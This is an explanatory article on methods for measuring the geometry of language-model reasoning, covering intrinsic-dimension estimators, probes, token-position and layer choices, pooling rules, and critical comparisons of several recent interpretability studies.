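# Choosing tokens, layers and control tasks when measuring the geometry of language-model reasoning

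## What is a reasoning manifold, and how is one measured?

A *reasoning manifold* is a hypothesized low-dimensional structure that a large language model's internal activations occupy while the model works through a problem. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, as the surface of the earth does, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move along it. If activations do stay on such a structure during reasoning, a few coordinates might describe a process that otherwise takes thousands to describe, and a departure from the structure might show where a solution goes wrong. Researchers can't observe the structure directly, so they estimate it from samples of activations, and the estimate depends on which activations they sample and what they compute from them.

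### What a generated solution leaves behind

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and generates text one token at a time. At each token position it has a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an output from this vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds that output to the vector. The running vector is called the *residual stream*, and its value after a given layer is a *hidden state*. On a math problem, a model usually generates intermediate text, called the *chain of thought*, before its final answer. Every token in the chain of thought has a hidden state at every layer.

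A batch of solved problems therefore yields an array indexed by problem, token, layer and dimension. The hidden state for problem $i$, token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is a vector $\mathbf{h}_{i,t}^{(\ell)} \in \mathbb{R}^d$ of length $d$. The token axis is ragged because each solution has its own length $T_i$. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers. A 5,000-token solution produces about 502 million numbers (5,000 × 28 × 3,584), and 500 such solutions produce about 251 billion.

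Storage limits alone force researchers to choose which tokens and layers to keep. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) kept every tenth token at five evenly spaced layers, which for this model shrinks the array by a factor of 56. Their archive, which covers 11 models and 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic, still takes up about 3 terabytes. All 11 are open-weight models that they ran on their own machines. They used closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro only to help estimate how hard each problem is, based on whether the models answered it correctly.

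### One name for several objects

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *REMA*, define the reasoning manifold through correctness: it is the structure that the representations of correctly reasoned solutions form. To approximate it at a given layer they average the hidden states of all generated tokens,

$$\mathbf{z}_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathbf{h}_{i,t}^{(\ell)},$$

and keep the averages from the problems that the model solved. Each solution becomes one point, and its order in time disappears. The cloud can be small. Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 17.4 per cent of the 500 competition problems that they took from the MATH benchmark, so about 87 points stand in for the manifold there.

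Other researchers pool the hidden states of many tokens from many solutions into one cloud of points. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 grade-school word problems with at most 30 generated tokens each, so the cloud at each layer has at most 1,500 points. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) also pools tokens or steps from all solutions, and its claim of "structured low-dimensional reasoning manifolds" is about that pool. Each point represents one token or step in a solution, so longer solutions contribute more points unless the researcher caps the number per solution.

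A third group keeps the hidden states in order and studies the path they form. Gjølbye and colleagues follow one solution at one layer from sampled token to sampled token. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the tokens within each reasoning step, which gives one point per step and 8 to 16 points per argument. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the single hidden state just before each "Step" marker in the text and one more just before the marker that announces the answer.

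The choice of object can determine the dimension before any estimator is applied. If a hundred solutions of equal length each trace a straight line due north, from starting points scattered over a wall running east to west, then each path has dimension one. The average of each solution is the midpoint of its path, and these midpoints lie on a second wall parallel to the first, so they have dimension two. The tokens from all the solutions together fill a solid block of dimension three, and any of the three numbers could be defended as "the dimension of reasoning" in this example.

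### The statistics

Most of the dimension estimates in this literature rest on distances between neighbouring points. The *TwoNN* estimator, which Facco and colleagues published in 2017, needs only two distances per point: $r_{i,1}$ to the nearest neighbour and $r_{i,2}$ to the second nearest. Let $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$, and suppose that the points have constant density at this small scale. Given the distance to the second neighbour, the first neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere within a ball of that radius. The volume of a $d$-dimensional ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius, so

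$$P(\mu_i > x) = x^{-d}.$$

On a line, half of all points should have a second neighbour more than twice as far off as the first. On a plane the share is a quarter, and in ten dimensions it is about one in a thousand. It follows that $\log \mu_i$ has mean $1/d$, which gives the estimate

$$\hat d_{\text{TwoNN}} = \frac{n}{\log\mu_1+\log\mu_2+\dots+\log\mu_n}.$$

Four points with ratios 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1 have a mean log ratio of 0.344, so their estimated dimension $d$ is 1/0.344, or about 2.9. Gjølbye and colleagues calculate $d$ this way and look for neighbours only within the same solution. Li and colleagues look for neighbours among different solutions and estimate $d$ by fitting a straight line to the distribution of the log ratios.

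An older estimator, due to Levina and Bickel, uses $k$ neighbours instead of two:

$$\hat d = \frac{N(k-1)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j<k}\log\left(r_{i,k}/r_{i,j}\right)},$$

where $i$ runs over all $N$ points and $r_{i,j}$ is the distance from point $i$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour.

With $k=2$, this is the same as TwoNN. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* sets $k$ to 20 and averages the logarithms over all points before inverting. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, sets $k$ to 10, inverts for each point separately and reports the median. The section on estimators covers how much these choices affect the estimate.

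*PCA90* measures something else. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in a cloud of points and ranks them by the variance $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ that each one carries. PCA90 is the number of directions needed to reach 90 per cent of the total:

$$\text{PCA90} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{j\le k}\lambda_j}{\sum_j\lambda_j}\ge 0.90\right\}.$$

If the variances are 6, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three add up to 9 of the total 10, so PCA90 is 3. Anderson uses a threshold of 95 per cent and writes $d_{95}$, which is 4 here. PCA counts straight directions, while TwoNN follows a surface as it bends, so the two can differ widely on the same points. For points scattered evenly around a circle, TwoNN gives about 1 and PCA90 gives 2. A path that winds through many directions can have a TwoNN dimension near 1 and a PCA90 in the dozens.

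*Directness* applies only to paths. It is the straight-line distance between the two ends divided by the distance travelled:

$$D = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_T-\mathbf{h}_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \mathbf{h}_t-\mathbf{h}_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

Directness is the straight-line distance from the start of a path to its end, divided by the length of the path. A walker who goes three kilometres east and then four north has walked seven kilometres and is five from the start, so the directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. A straight walk scores 1 and a round trip scores 0.

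*Menger curvature* measures how sharply a path bends at three consecutive points $A$, $B$ and $C$. It is the reciprocal of the radius $R$ of the circle through them:

$$\kappa(A,B,C) = \frac{4\,\text{Area}(ABC)}{|AB|\,|BC|\,|AC|} = \frac{1}{R}.$$

Three points on a line have zero curvature. A right-angled turn with legs of length 1 forms a triangle of area one half, and its curvature is $2/\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Unlike the other statistics so far, curvature depends on scale, and doubling the length of every hidden state halves it. Raw curvatures are therefore unsafe to compare between layers or models whose hidden states differ in size. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by correlating the curvature profiles of two paths, since scale does not affect a correlation. Gjølbye and colleagues use the standard deviation of the curvature along a path, which does depend on scale, but they rank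 problems within one model and one layer. The two groups also measure curvature over different distances, since three consecutive points span three whole reasoning steps for Zhou and colleagues and about twenty tokens for Gjølbye and colleagues.

The last tool tests whether two kinds of hidden state lie apart. A linear *probe* learns a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ from labelled examples, and assigns a new hidden state to the first kind if $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b>0$. The boundary between the two kinds is therefore flat, and *linear separability* is the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 500 points in general position under any labelling, even a random one, so accuracy on the training examples is uninformative. Sun and colleagues train one linear probe per step number, for instance "Step 3" against all other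 steps, and repeat this with shuffled labels as a control. Li and colleagues separate correct from incorrect solutions with a classifier that can draw curved boundaries (a support vector machine with a radial kernel). Such a classifier can separate a ring from a blob at its centre, which a flat boundary cannot, so its high accuracy does not establish linear separability.

### An intrinsic dimension of a different kind

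The phrase "intrinsic dimension" has a second meaning in research on reasoning. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models on word problems whose solutions came in different styles, and asked how many trainable parameters the model needed in order to learn each style. Their definition is

$$d_{\text{int}} = \min\{d : \mathcal{A}(d)\ge\tau\},$$

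where $d$ is the number of trainable parameters, $\mathcal{A}(d)$ is the training accuracy that the model reaches with them, and $\tau$ is a threshold common to all styles. To vary $d$ they used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. The number of parameters then follows from the rank of the thin matrices and from how many weight matrices receive them.

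For the 4-billion-parameter model, the count was 5,246 million when the training solutions gave only an answer, 3.92 million when they gave a short explanation, and 1.49 million when they were programs that a computer then executed. Adding two irrelevant steps to the short explanation raised the count to 533 million. Across the 14 solution styles, lower counts correlated with higher test accuracy (rank correlation of 0.93).

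These are counts of weights that describe how easily a model learns a set of training texts, and Prasad and colleagues did not need to record hidden states to obtain them. An activation dimension counts directions of variation among hidden states in a model whose weights stay fixed, and it cannot exceed the few thousand numbers in a hidden state. A study that finds low-dimensional activations therefore does not replicate one that finds good reasoning has low intrinsic dimension, measured in weights. The two quantities may be related, but testing this would require measuring both on the same models and texts.

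### Five study designs side by side

The table sets out what five studies of activations recorded and compared.

| Study | Tokens read | Pooling | Layers | Comparison | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | All generated tokens, answer included | Mean over the whole output, one point per problem | All | Correct against incorrect solutions | Eight open models, 3B to 90B: Qwen3, Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2, LLaVA-OneVision |
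| Zhou and colleagues | All tokens of arguments that GPT-5 wrote | Mean within each step, ordered path | Final | Same logic, same topic or same language; steps in shuffled order | Six open models, 0.5B to 8B: Qwen1.5, Qwen2, Qwen3, Llama 3 |
| Sun and colleagues | The token before each "Step" marker and before the answer marker | None | All for probes, final for distances | Step numbers; correct against incorrect; three training regimes; shuffled labels | Llama 3.1 8B: base, instruction-tuned, reasoning-distilled |
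| Gjølbye and colleagues | Every tenth token before the final answer | None, ordered path | Five, evenly spaced | Easy against hard problems; reasoning-trained models against instruction-tuned counterparts | Eleven open models, 7B to 32B: Qwen, Llama, Phi |
| Anderson | Last prompt token for overall dimension and clustering; all generated tokens, up to 512, for path statistics | None | Final | Law, science, code and mathematics; small against large model | Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, both instruction-tuned |

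No two rows agree in every column, and some of the differences go beyond sampling. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the models process text from another model instead of producing the reasoning whose geometry the study describes. Zhou and colleagues therefore present their theory as one of understanding, and they decline to relate it to the accuracy of answers. Anderson computes the headline dimensions from the last token of the prompt, before the first word of reasoning.

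Because of that last choice, two similar findings are weaker evidence for one low-dimensional manifold than they appear. Li and colleagues find TwoNN dimensions far below the width of the hidden state, and Anderson finds intrinsic dimensions between 15 and 25 in every domain and at both model sizes. But the estimate by Li and colleagues describes averages over complete outputs, whereas Anderson's describes how the model represents a set of questions and would be the same if the model had never generated a token.

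Findings that seem to contradict each other may also come from measuring different things. Zhou and colleagues model reasoning as a smooth flow, while Anderson reports that consecutive movements tend to reverse, with an average cosine of about −0.4 between one step $\mathbf{h}_{t+1}-\mathbf{h}_t$ and the next. But Anderson's steps run between neighbouring tokens, and those of Zhou and colleagues run between averages over whole sentences, which cancel much of the variation from token to token. A single model could therefore show both patterns at the same layer. The figure of −0.4 also needs a baseline. If successive hidden states were independent draws from one distribution with total variance $\sigma^2$, neighbouring steps would have an expected inner product of $-\sigma^2$ and an expected squared length of $2\sigma^2$, so their cosine would be near −0.5 even though the states followed no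 path.

To test one result against another properly, a researcher would hold the text, tokens, layer and statistic fixed and change only the object measured. Gjølbye and colleagues' published archive makes this feasible for at least one pair of studies, because it stores hidden states by problem, model, run, layer and token position. A researcher could use the same files to estimate the TwoNN dimension within each stored path, then average each path to a single point, as Li and colleagues do, and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud. The two numbers could differ considerably without either study being wrong, as the toy example of the northward lines suggests.

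## Which token positions should be read?

A hidden state depends on the text up to and including its own token, and on nothing after it. At the last token of the prompt, the state can hold the question and whatever the model has already computed about it, but it cannot reflect any reasoning text. At the answer, it depends on the whole solution. The next token matters too, because the model predicts it from the state at the final layer $L$:

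$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(W\,\operatorname{norm}\left(\mathbf{h}_t^{(L)}\right)\right).$$

Here norm rescales the state to a standard size, $W$ is a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Two positions that lead to different predictions therefore have different final-layer states. For example, a state just before a line break and a state just before a digit differ even if both come from the same point in an argument. At lower layers, the state is less closely tied to the next token and may also hold information that later positions retrieve through *attention*, the operation by which a layer draws on earlier tokens.

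| Position | What the state can reflect | What usually comes next | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question, and anything computed from it so far | The first word of the reply | No reasoning text exists yet |
| Every chain-of-thought token | All text so far | Anything | Digits, punctuation and ordinary words mix; long solutions supply more points |
| Every tenth token | All text so far | Anything | The choice of words is arbitrary; path statistics depend on the spacing |
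| Step boundary | The completed steps | "Step", a number or a new line | Step number rises with position in the text |
| Selected "thinking tokens" | The text up to a word such as "wait" | Often a check or a change of approach | The selection fixes the wording and favours some problems |
| Token before the answer | The whole solution | The answer | The text may already contain the answer |
| Answer token | The whole solution and the answer | The end of the text, or a comment | The answer is readable from the text alone |

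### From the prompt into the chain of thought

The last prompt token suits questions about what a model has worked out before it writes anything. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trains a probe there to test whether the model has already computed the answer, and Gjølbye and colleagues train probes there to predict how hard the problem is. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one at this position needs care. Gjølbye and colleagues give their R1-distilled models a prefix that opens the thinking block, while the instruction-tuned counterparts get the same problem without it. If the prefix counts as part of the prompt, the last prompt tokens of the two models are different and have different continuations, and the states would differ for that reason alone.

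Only some tokens in a chain of thought have hidden states that can lead the model to the correct answer on their own. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. In the answer-only run, they then replaced the state at the last prompt token with each chain-of-thought state in turn and let the model continue. On average, 17 per cent of the states led Llama to the correct answer, or about 33 tokens in a chain of its average length, 197 tokens. For Qwen, the average was 28 per cent.

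A failed copy does not prove that a state lacks the information, however. Llama answers 46 per cent of these questions correctly from the answer-only prompt with no copying at all, so many of the copied states must have made a good answer worse. Mehrafarin and Konstas also worked near the top of each model, where a state is already close to a prediction of its own next token. A copy may succeed simply because the chain was about to write the answer. Even so, the successful and failed states differ systematically. A linear probe told them apart on new questions with a mean AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.)

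For that test, Mehrafarin and Konstas put all states from one question in either the training data or the test data, because states from the same chain are strongly correlated. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) takes the same precaution with Gemma-2-9B-IT. Its probes read states before, at and after a point where the researchers altered the chain of thought, and predict whether the model bypasses the alteration or carries the error forward. An ablation over the three positions changed accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, so neighbouring positions can be nearly interchangeable for one property even when tokens across the whole chain differ widely in another.

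Reading every tenth token saves storage, but it also changes the path. Leaving out intermediate points can only shorten a path, so between the same two ends a wider spacing never lowers directness. How far directness rises depends on the kind of movement:

- On a straight line, directness stays the same.
- In a random walk, ten steps together cover about $\sqrt{10}$ times the distance of one. The measured path shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, and directness rises by the same factor.
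- If the states scatter independently around one spot, a jump across ten tokens is as long as a jump across one. The path then has a tenth as many jumps, and directness rises tenfold.

A directness value from every tenth token is therefore not comparable with one from every token, even for the same model and text.

Some researchers prefer to select words that seem to mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "wait". Qian and colleagues (2025), cited by Sun and colleagues, call these "thinking tokens" and describe them as information peaks. But selecting these words does not sample solutions evenly. Gjølbye and colleagues had three language models label each sentence by its function, and plotted the labels for ten programming solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Sentences that verify a result were concentrated towards the end, while changes of strategy and expressions of doubt occurred throughout.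 The labelled behaviours were denser on harder problems. A cloud of states taken at "wait" would probably contain too many points from hard problems, and every point would come from the same word.

### Reading at step boundaries

Step boundaries could provide a position that means the same thing in every solution. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds the ends of steps by pattern matching and trains probes there on labels such as the arithmetic operation in each step. Sun and colleagues instead prompted the base, instruction-tuned and R1-distilled variants of Llama 3.1 8B to mark the boundaries in their output, by beginning each step with "Step" and its number and putting a marker before the final answer. Most of the problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

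The probes, one for each step number, read the state just before each marker. They identified Step 1 with accuracy above 0.99 at every layer in all three variants, and Step 2 reached that level by layer 2. Later steps reached high accuracy only at deeper layers. For Step 5, accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.77 at layer 0 and passed 0.90 only after layer 6. Probes trained on one variant also worked on the others, with best-layer accuracies between 0.87 and 1.00.

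To check that the result did not depend on the prescribed format, they prompted the instruction-tuned model only to think step by step. It still wrote "Step" markers in 64.5 per cent of its answers. For the other answers, they used paragraph breaks, line breaks, list numbers or sentence ends as step boundaries. Probes trained on the prescribed format reached best-layer accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93 on these free-form solutions, whereas probes trained on shuffled step numbers reached only 0.59.

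Sun and colleagues also predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Features from the first two steps gave an average AUC of about 0.63 across layers. The state before the answer marker, combined with its change from the last step, gave 0.83 on average and 0.87 at the best layer. They take this as evidence that correctness is reflected in the path to the final state as well as in the state itself. Their averages over three random seeds weaken that reading. The final state alone reached 0.859 at its best layer, compared with 0.853 when the change was included, so reading one well-chosen position seems to work as well here as including the path.

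That position also comes very late. The last step of a word problem usually states the result, so the model has often written its answer before the marker. The prediction also transfers poorly. Its AUC falls to 0.73 on the harder MATH-500 problems, 0.64 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 0.60 on free-form GSM8K.

### Progress in reasoning or position in the text?

The result for Step 1 can't support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the geometry of the steps "reflects genuine reasoning progress rather than formatting artifacts". Their prompt ends with "Solution:", so the state just before "Step 1" belongs to the prompt, while every other state in the comparison comes from generated text. A probe can therefore identify Step 1 just by detecting the end of the prompt. This would explain why it succeeds even at layer 0, where a state still depends mostly on its own token.

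The same caution applies to the answer marker. At layer 0, it can be identified with accuracy above 0.99 in the R1-distilled model, 0.93 in the base model and 0.80 in the instruction-tuned one. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training, which they say makes the model settle earlier into a region associated with stopping. A simpler explanation at such an early layer is that the distilled model tends to write a different token before the marker. Counting the tokens at that position would show which explanation is right.

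From Step 2 onwards, the step number rises with two other quantities, the token position and the count of earlier markers. A rough calculation shows how far position alone could go. Llama 3.1 8B writes 179 tokens per GSM8K problem in Mehrafarin and Konstas's runs, and the instruction-tuned model averages 4.5 steps in Sun and colleagues' runs, which makes about 40 tokens per step. Suppose that step lengths vary independently and normally around 40 with a standard deviation of 10. The boundary before Step $k$ then lies

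$$40(k-1)\ \pm\ 10\sqrt{k-1}$$

tokens into the solution. Someone who knew only the token position could tell Step 2 from Step 3 about 95 per cent of the time, and Step 4 from Step 5 about 86 per cent of the time. Early steps would be easier to recognise than late ones, which is also the pattern in the probes. (To pick out a middle step with a flat boundary, a probe would need position to lie along a curve in the space of hidden states, since no single cut isolates the middle of a straight line.)

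It is not known whether Llama's states encode position this finely. The nearest evidence is in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025). The researchers divided math solutions from three small reasoning models into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a single hidden state came from. The probes were right 27 to 36 per cent of the time, and 13 to 25 per cent of the time on solutions longer than 16,000 tokens. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The researchers warn that such a probe may pick up token position and typical length instead of progress towards an answer. Probes can thus partly read position in the text from hidden states, but this test concerned relative position, in solutions that can be far longer than those for GSM8K.

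The shuffled-label control cannot distinguish a probe that relies on progress from one that relies on position. Shuffling breaks the link between the step number and everything correlated with it, including token position, the count of earlier markers, the end of the prompt and any real progress. A probe that relied on position alone would also drop to chance. The control rules out fitting noise as the explanation for the probes' success, but it does not show which of these correlates they use.

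The free-form solutions provide a better test, because in about a third of them the model wrote no "Step" markers for a probe to count. But position and the number of earlier paragraphs or list items still rise with the label. The accuracies are also hard to interpret without a base rate. A solution supplies 5.5 states on average (4.5 steps and one answer marker), so a rule that always answered "not Step 2" would have an accuracy of about 0.82. The free-form accuracies for Steps 2 to 4 are 0.83 and 0.84. Sun and colleagues weighted the classes equally in training, so their probes don't follow that rule, as the shuffled probes' accuracy of 0.59 shows. But with this weighting, an accuracy of 0.84 could reflect either good recognition of both classes or many false alarms. Calculating accuracy separately for each class would distinguish the two.

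The transfer between variants of the model is stronger evidence, and it counts against the paper's interpretation. The instruction-tuned model averages 4.5 steps, the base model 6.6 and the distilled model 6.9. Sun and colleagues argue that if probes transfer despite these differences, the geometry must follow reasoning progress rather than the absolute step number. But Step 3 completes three quarters of a four-step solution and less than half of a seven-step one, so a probe that recognises both as "Step 3" is following the step number. The prompt requires the model to keep track of this number, because it must write the right one after the next "Step".

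A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing states at the same token position, some taken before Step 3 of a terse solution and others before Step 2 of a wordy one. Asking the model to start numbering its steps at 4 would separate the written number from the amount of work done. The correctness result is less vulnerable to this problem because Sun and colleagues tested for length. The number of steps alone gave an AUC of 0.649, and the full predictor still had an AUC of 0.847 after they balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions.

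### A signal that comes and goes

An intermediate result may be easy to read at one token and hard a few lines later. Polo, Chun and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability During Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked such results through whole solutions. They gave Mistral's open-weight Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 nested expressions of the form "(True and False) or (True xor True)", each with 31 operations. The model solved the operations in a fixed order, writing a header line, a logic line and a result line for each. It reached 98 per cent accuracy this way but 59 per cent when it had to answer at once, so it needed the written steps to reach high accuracy.

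Polo and colleagues read states at the last token of the fixed phrases that come before the word "True" or "False", such as the colon after "Result". They never read a state at the word itself, because the text there gives the result whether or not the model has computed it. At each position they read, they divided the 256 states by the true value of one operation and measured how easily a flat boundary separates the two groups.

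Their measure is *manifold capacity*. Project the states onto a random subspace, and let $N^*$ be the number of dimensions at which a flat boundary succeeds half of the time. For two groups, the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{N^*}.$$

Well-separated groups remain separable when projected onto a few dimensions, so they have a high capacity. If 16 dimensions are enough to separate them, $\alpha$ is 0.125. For random labels on 256 points in general position, Cover's theorem gives $N^* = 128$, half the number of points, so the chance level is about 0.016. The projection is needed because even random labels would be separable in the full 4,096 dimensions.

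For each operation, capacity peaks sharply just before the model writes the result, then falls almost to the baseline. It rises again, less steeply, when a later operation requires the result. The accuracy of ordinary probes varies less, staying above 90 per cent while the model solves the next two operations. Polo and colleagues infer that the information remains in the hidden state but is no longer arranged for immediate use.

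Researchers who read only the last prompt token would have missed all of these peaks. If they had read only the state before the final answer, they would probably have found the last operation and its two inputs separable and the other 28 near baseline. They might then have concluded that the model does not represent its intermediate results separably. Estimating dimension would not have revealed the pattern at any position, because both the TwoNN dimension and a PCA-based measure stay near 10 throughout.

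Some of the first peak may reflect preparation for the next word. At the colon after "Result", the directions that separate true from false are nearly the same for all operations, as expected if the model is about to write "True" or "False". At the colon after "Logic", a line earlier, the directions are mostly unrelated, except for the innermost operations. Polo and colleagues' heat maps show capacity already rising at the "Logic" colon in the middle layers, so preparation for the next word does not explain the whole signal.

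Polo and colleagues tested the second rise separately, including with a version of the task in which the model had to replace the whole logic expression with asterisks. The model never wrote the earlier results again, but their capacity still rose. This could be because the model was preparing to write the new result, which is correlated with the earlier ones since an "and" is true only if both its inputs are. In that case, the two inputs should separate along similar directions. But the directions point slightly away from each other in the standard version of the task, where Polo and colleagues measured them.

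The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task where Ministral judged whether an applicant met a set of criteria. It held when Ministral wrote its judgements in free sentences, with only a short label at the start of each line. All of these tasks have intermediate results in a known order, so the solutions can be lined up. Nobody yet knows where the corresponding peaks would fall in an open-ended proof.

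### Where does the reasoning end?

A study that reads a whole stretch of text also needs a rule for where to stop. Reasoning models usually put their chain of thought between an opening and a closing delimiter, and Gjølbye and colleagues take everything between the two as the solution segment. Instruction-tuned models have no such delimiters, so the segment ends at the first sign of an answer. In programming this is the line that opens a code block, in mathematics the command that boxes the final result, and in logic the first appearance of "SATISFIABLE" or "UNSATISFIABLE". If none of these appears, they use answer tags, and if there is no boundary at all, they count the whole output as reasoning. This happened in 2 to 3 per cent of solutions in the main set of models.

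The rules can pick out very different shares of the output. On programming problems, the median boundary falls at 91 to 97 per cent of the output for three of the reasoning models, but at 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which starts its code early and keeps writing after it. The analysis therefore excludes that model's explanation of its code, although some of it may be reasoning. The imbalance depends on the task, since in mathematics the median boundary for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is at 98 per cent.

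To see how much this matters, Gjølbye and colleagues compared the correlation between difficulty and directness in the cut segment and in the full output. The correlation changed by an average of 0.009 and a maximum of 0.028 for reasoning models, compared with an average of 0.090 and a maximum of 0.221 for the instruction-tuned baselines. Almost all of the uncertainty about the boundary therefore affects the baselines.

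In programming, the main result of Gjølbye and colleagues would hold even under the largest shift from moving the boundary, 0.221. After length correction, the median correlation is +0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for baselines, and that shift would close only about half of the gap. In mathematics the medians are +0.05 and −0.11, so the same shift would more than close the gap of 0.16. The real risk may be smaller, because they report that length-corrected correlations are more stable than raw ones when the boundary changes. Still, the gap in mathematics is small enough that the rule for ending the baseline's reasoning could account for much of it.

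## What does averaging over tokens do to the result?

After researchers decide where the reasoning starts and ends, they still have hundreds or thousands of hidden states for each solution. Many methods need a single vector per solution or per step, so researchers combine the states by *pooling*. The pooling rule determines which differences between solutions remain in the pooled vectors, and some rules also make the result depend on solution length.

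### Four pooling rules

For a solution with states $\mathbf{h}_1,\dots,\mathbf{h}_T$ at one layer, the common rules are these:

| Rule | Pooled vector | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{h}_t$ | The centre of the states | Their order and their spread |
| Last token | $\mathbf{h}_T$ | One state, computed from the whole text | All the other states |
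| Maximum | $z_j=\max_t h_{t,j}$ in each dimension $j$ | The highest value in each dimension | Order, low values, and which values occurred together |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_t a_t\mathbf{h}_t$, with weights $a_t\ge 0$ that add up to 1 | A centre closer to the heavily weighted tokens | Spread, and most of the order |

Suppose a solution has three tokens, with states (0, 4), (2, 0) and (4, 2). The mean is (2, 2), the last token's state is (4, 2) and the maximum of each coordinate gives (4, 4). If the order were reversed, the mean and the maximum would stay the same, but the last token's state would be (0, 4). A solution whose three states were all (2, 2) would have the same mean despite having no variation. The maximum combines coordinates from different tokens, so it can lie far from any state the model passed through.

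The weights in a weighted mean can come from the model's attention scores or from token position. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes a position-based rule that weights token $i$ in a step of $L$ tokens in proportion to $\exp\left(\frac{i-1}{L-1}\right)$. The exponent runs from 0 to 1, so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first, however long the step is. The result stays fairly close to an ordinary mean.

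A mean also gives all tokens equal weight, though some are more informative than others. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) also copied chain-of-thought states into direct-answer runs in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. States at verbs and entities led to correct solutions more often than states at mathematical tokens, which tended to produce text close to an answer but rarely the right one. In a solution full of equations, the mathematical tokens may dominate the mean.

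### One point per problem or one per token

Pooling changes what a cloud of points describes. Suppose that each state is the sum of a part $\mathbf{b}_i$ that stays constant throughout solution $i$ and a part $\mathbf{e}_{i,t}$ that varies independently from token to token. The constant part might reflect the subject of the problem or the style of the solution. If the two parts have variances $\beta^2$ and $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, then

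$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{token})=\beta^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{mean of } T \text{ tokens})=\beta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

With $\beta^2=0.1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $T=400$, differences between problems account for 98 per cent of the variance among the means but only 9 per cent of the variance among the tokens. A dimension estimated from the means therefore describes how problems differ, for instance in subject or wording, while one estimated from all tokens mostly describes how tokens differ, for instance how digits differ from words.

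### Measuring errors by their distance from correct solutions

REMA, the method that Li and colleagues built on mean-pooled points, measures how far each incorrect solution lies from the cloud of correct ones. For solution $i$ at layer $\ell$, the deviation is the average distance to the five nearest correct solutions, which form the set $N_5(i)$:

$$D_i^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j\in N_5(i)}\left\lVert \mathbf{z}_i^{(\ell)}-\mathbf{z}_j^{(\ell)}\right\rVert.$$

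They calculate the same quantity for the correct solutions and compare the two groups with Welch's test, which allows the groups to have different variances:

$$t=\frac{\bar D_{\text{error}}-\bar D_{\text{correct}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{error}}^2/n_{\text{error}}+s_{\text{correct}}^2/n_{\text{correct}}}}.$$

Here $\bar D$ is a group's mean deviation, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of solutions.

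The tasks include text problems from GSM8K, MATH and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions written by experts). They also include questions about images from MathVista, AI2D, VQAv2 and SNLI-VE (in which the model judges whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence). In all 27 combinations of model and task in the main results, incorrect solutions lie farther from the cloud of correct solutions than correct solutions lie from one another. Both groups have low dimension, so that property does not distinguish them.

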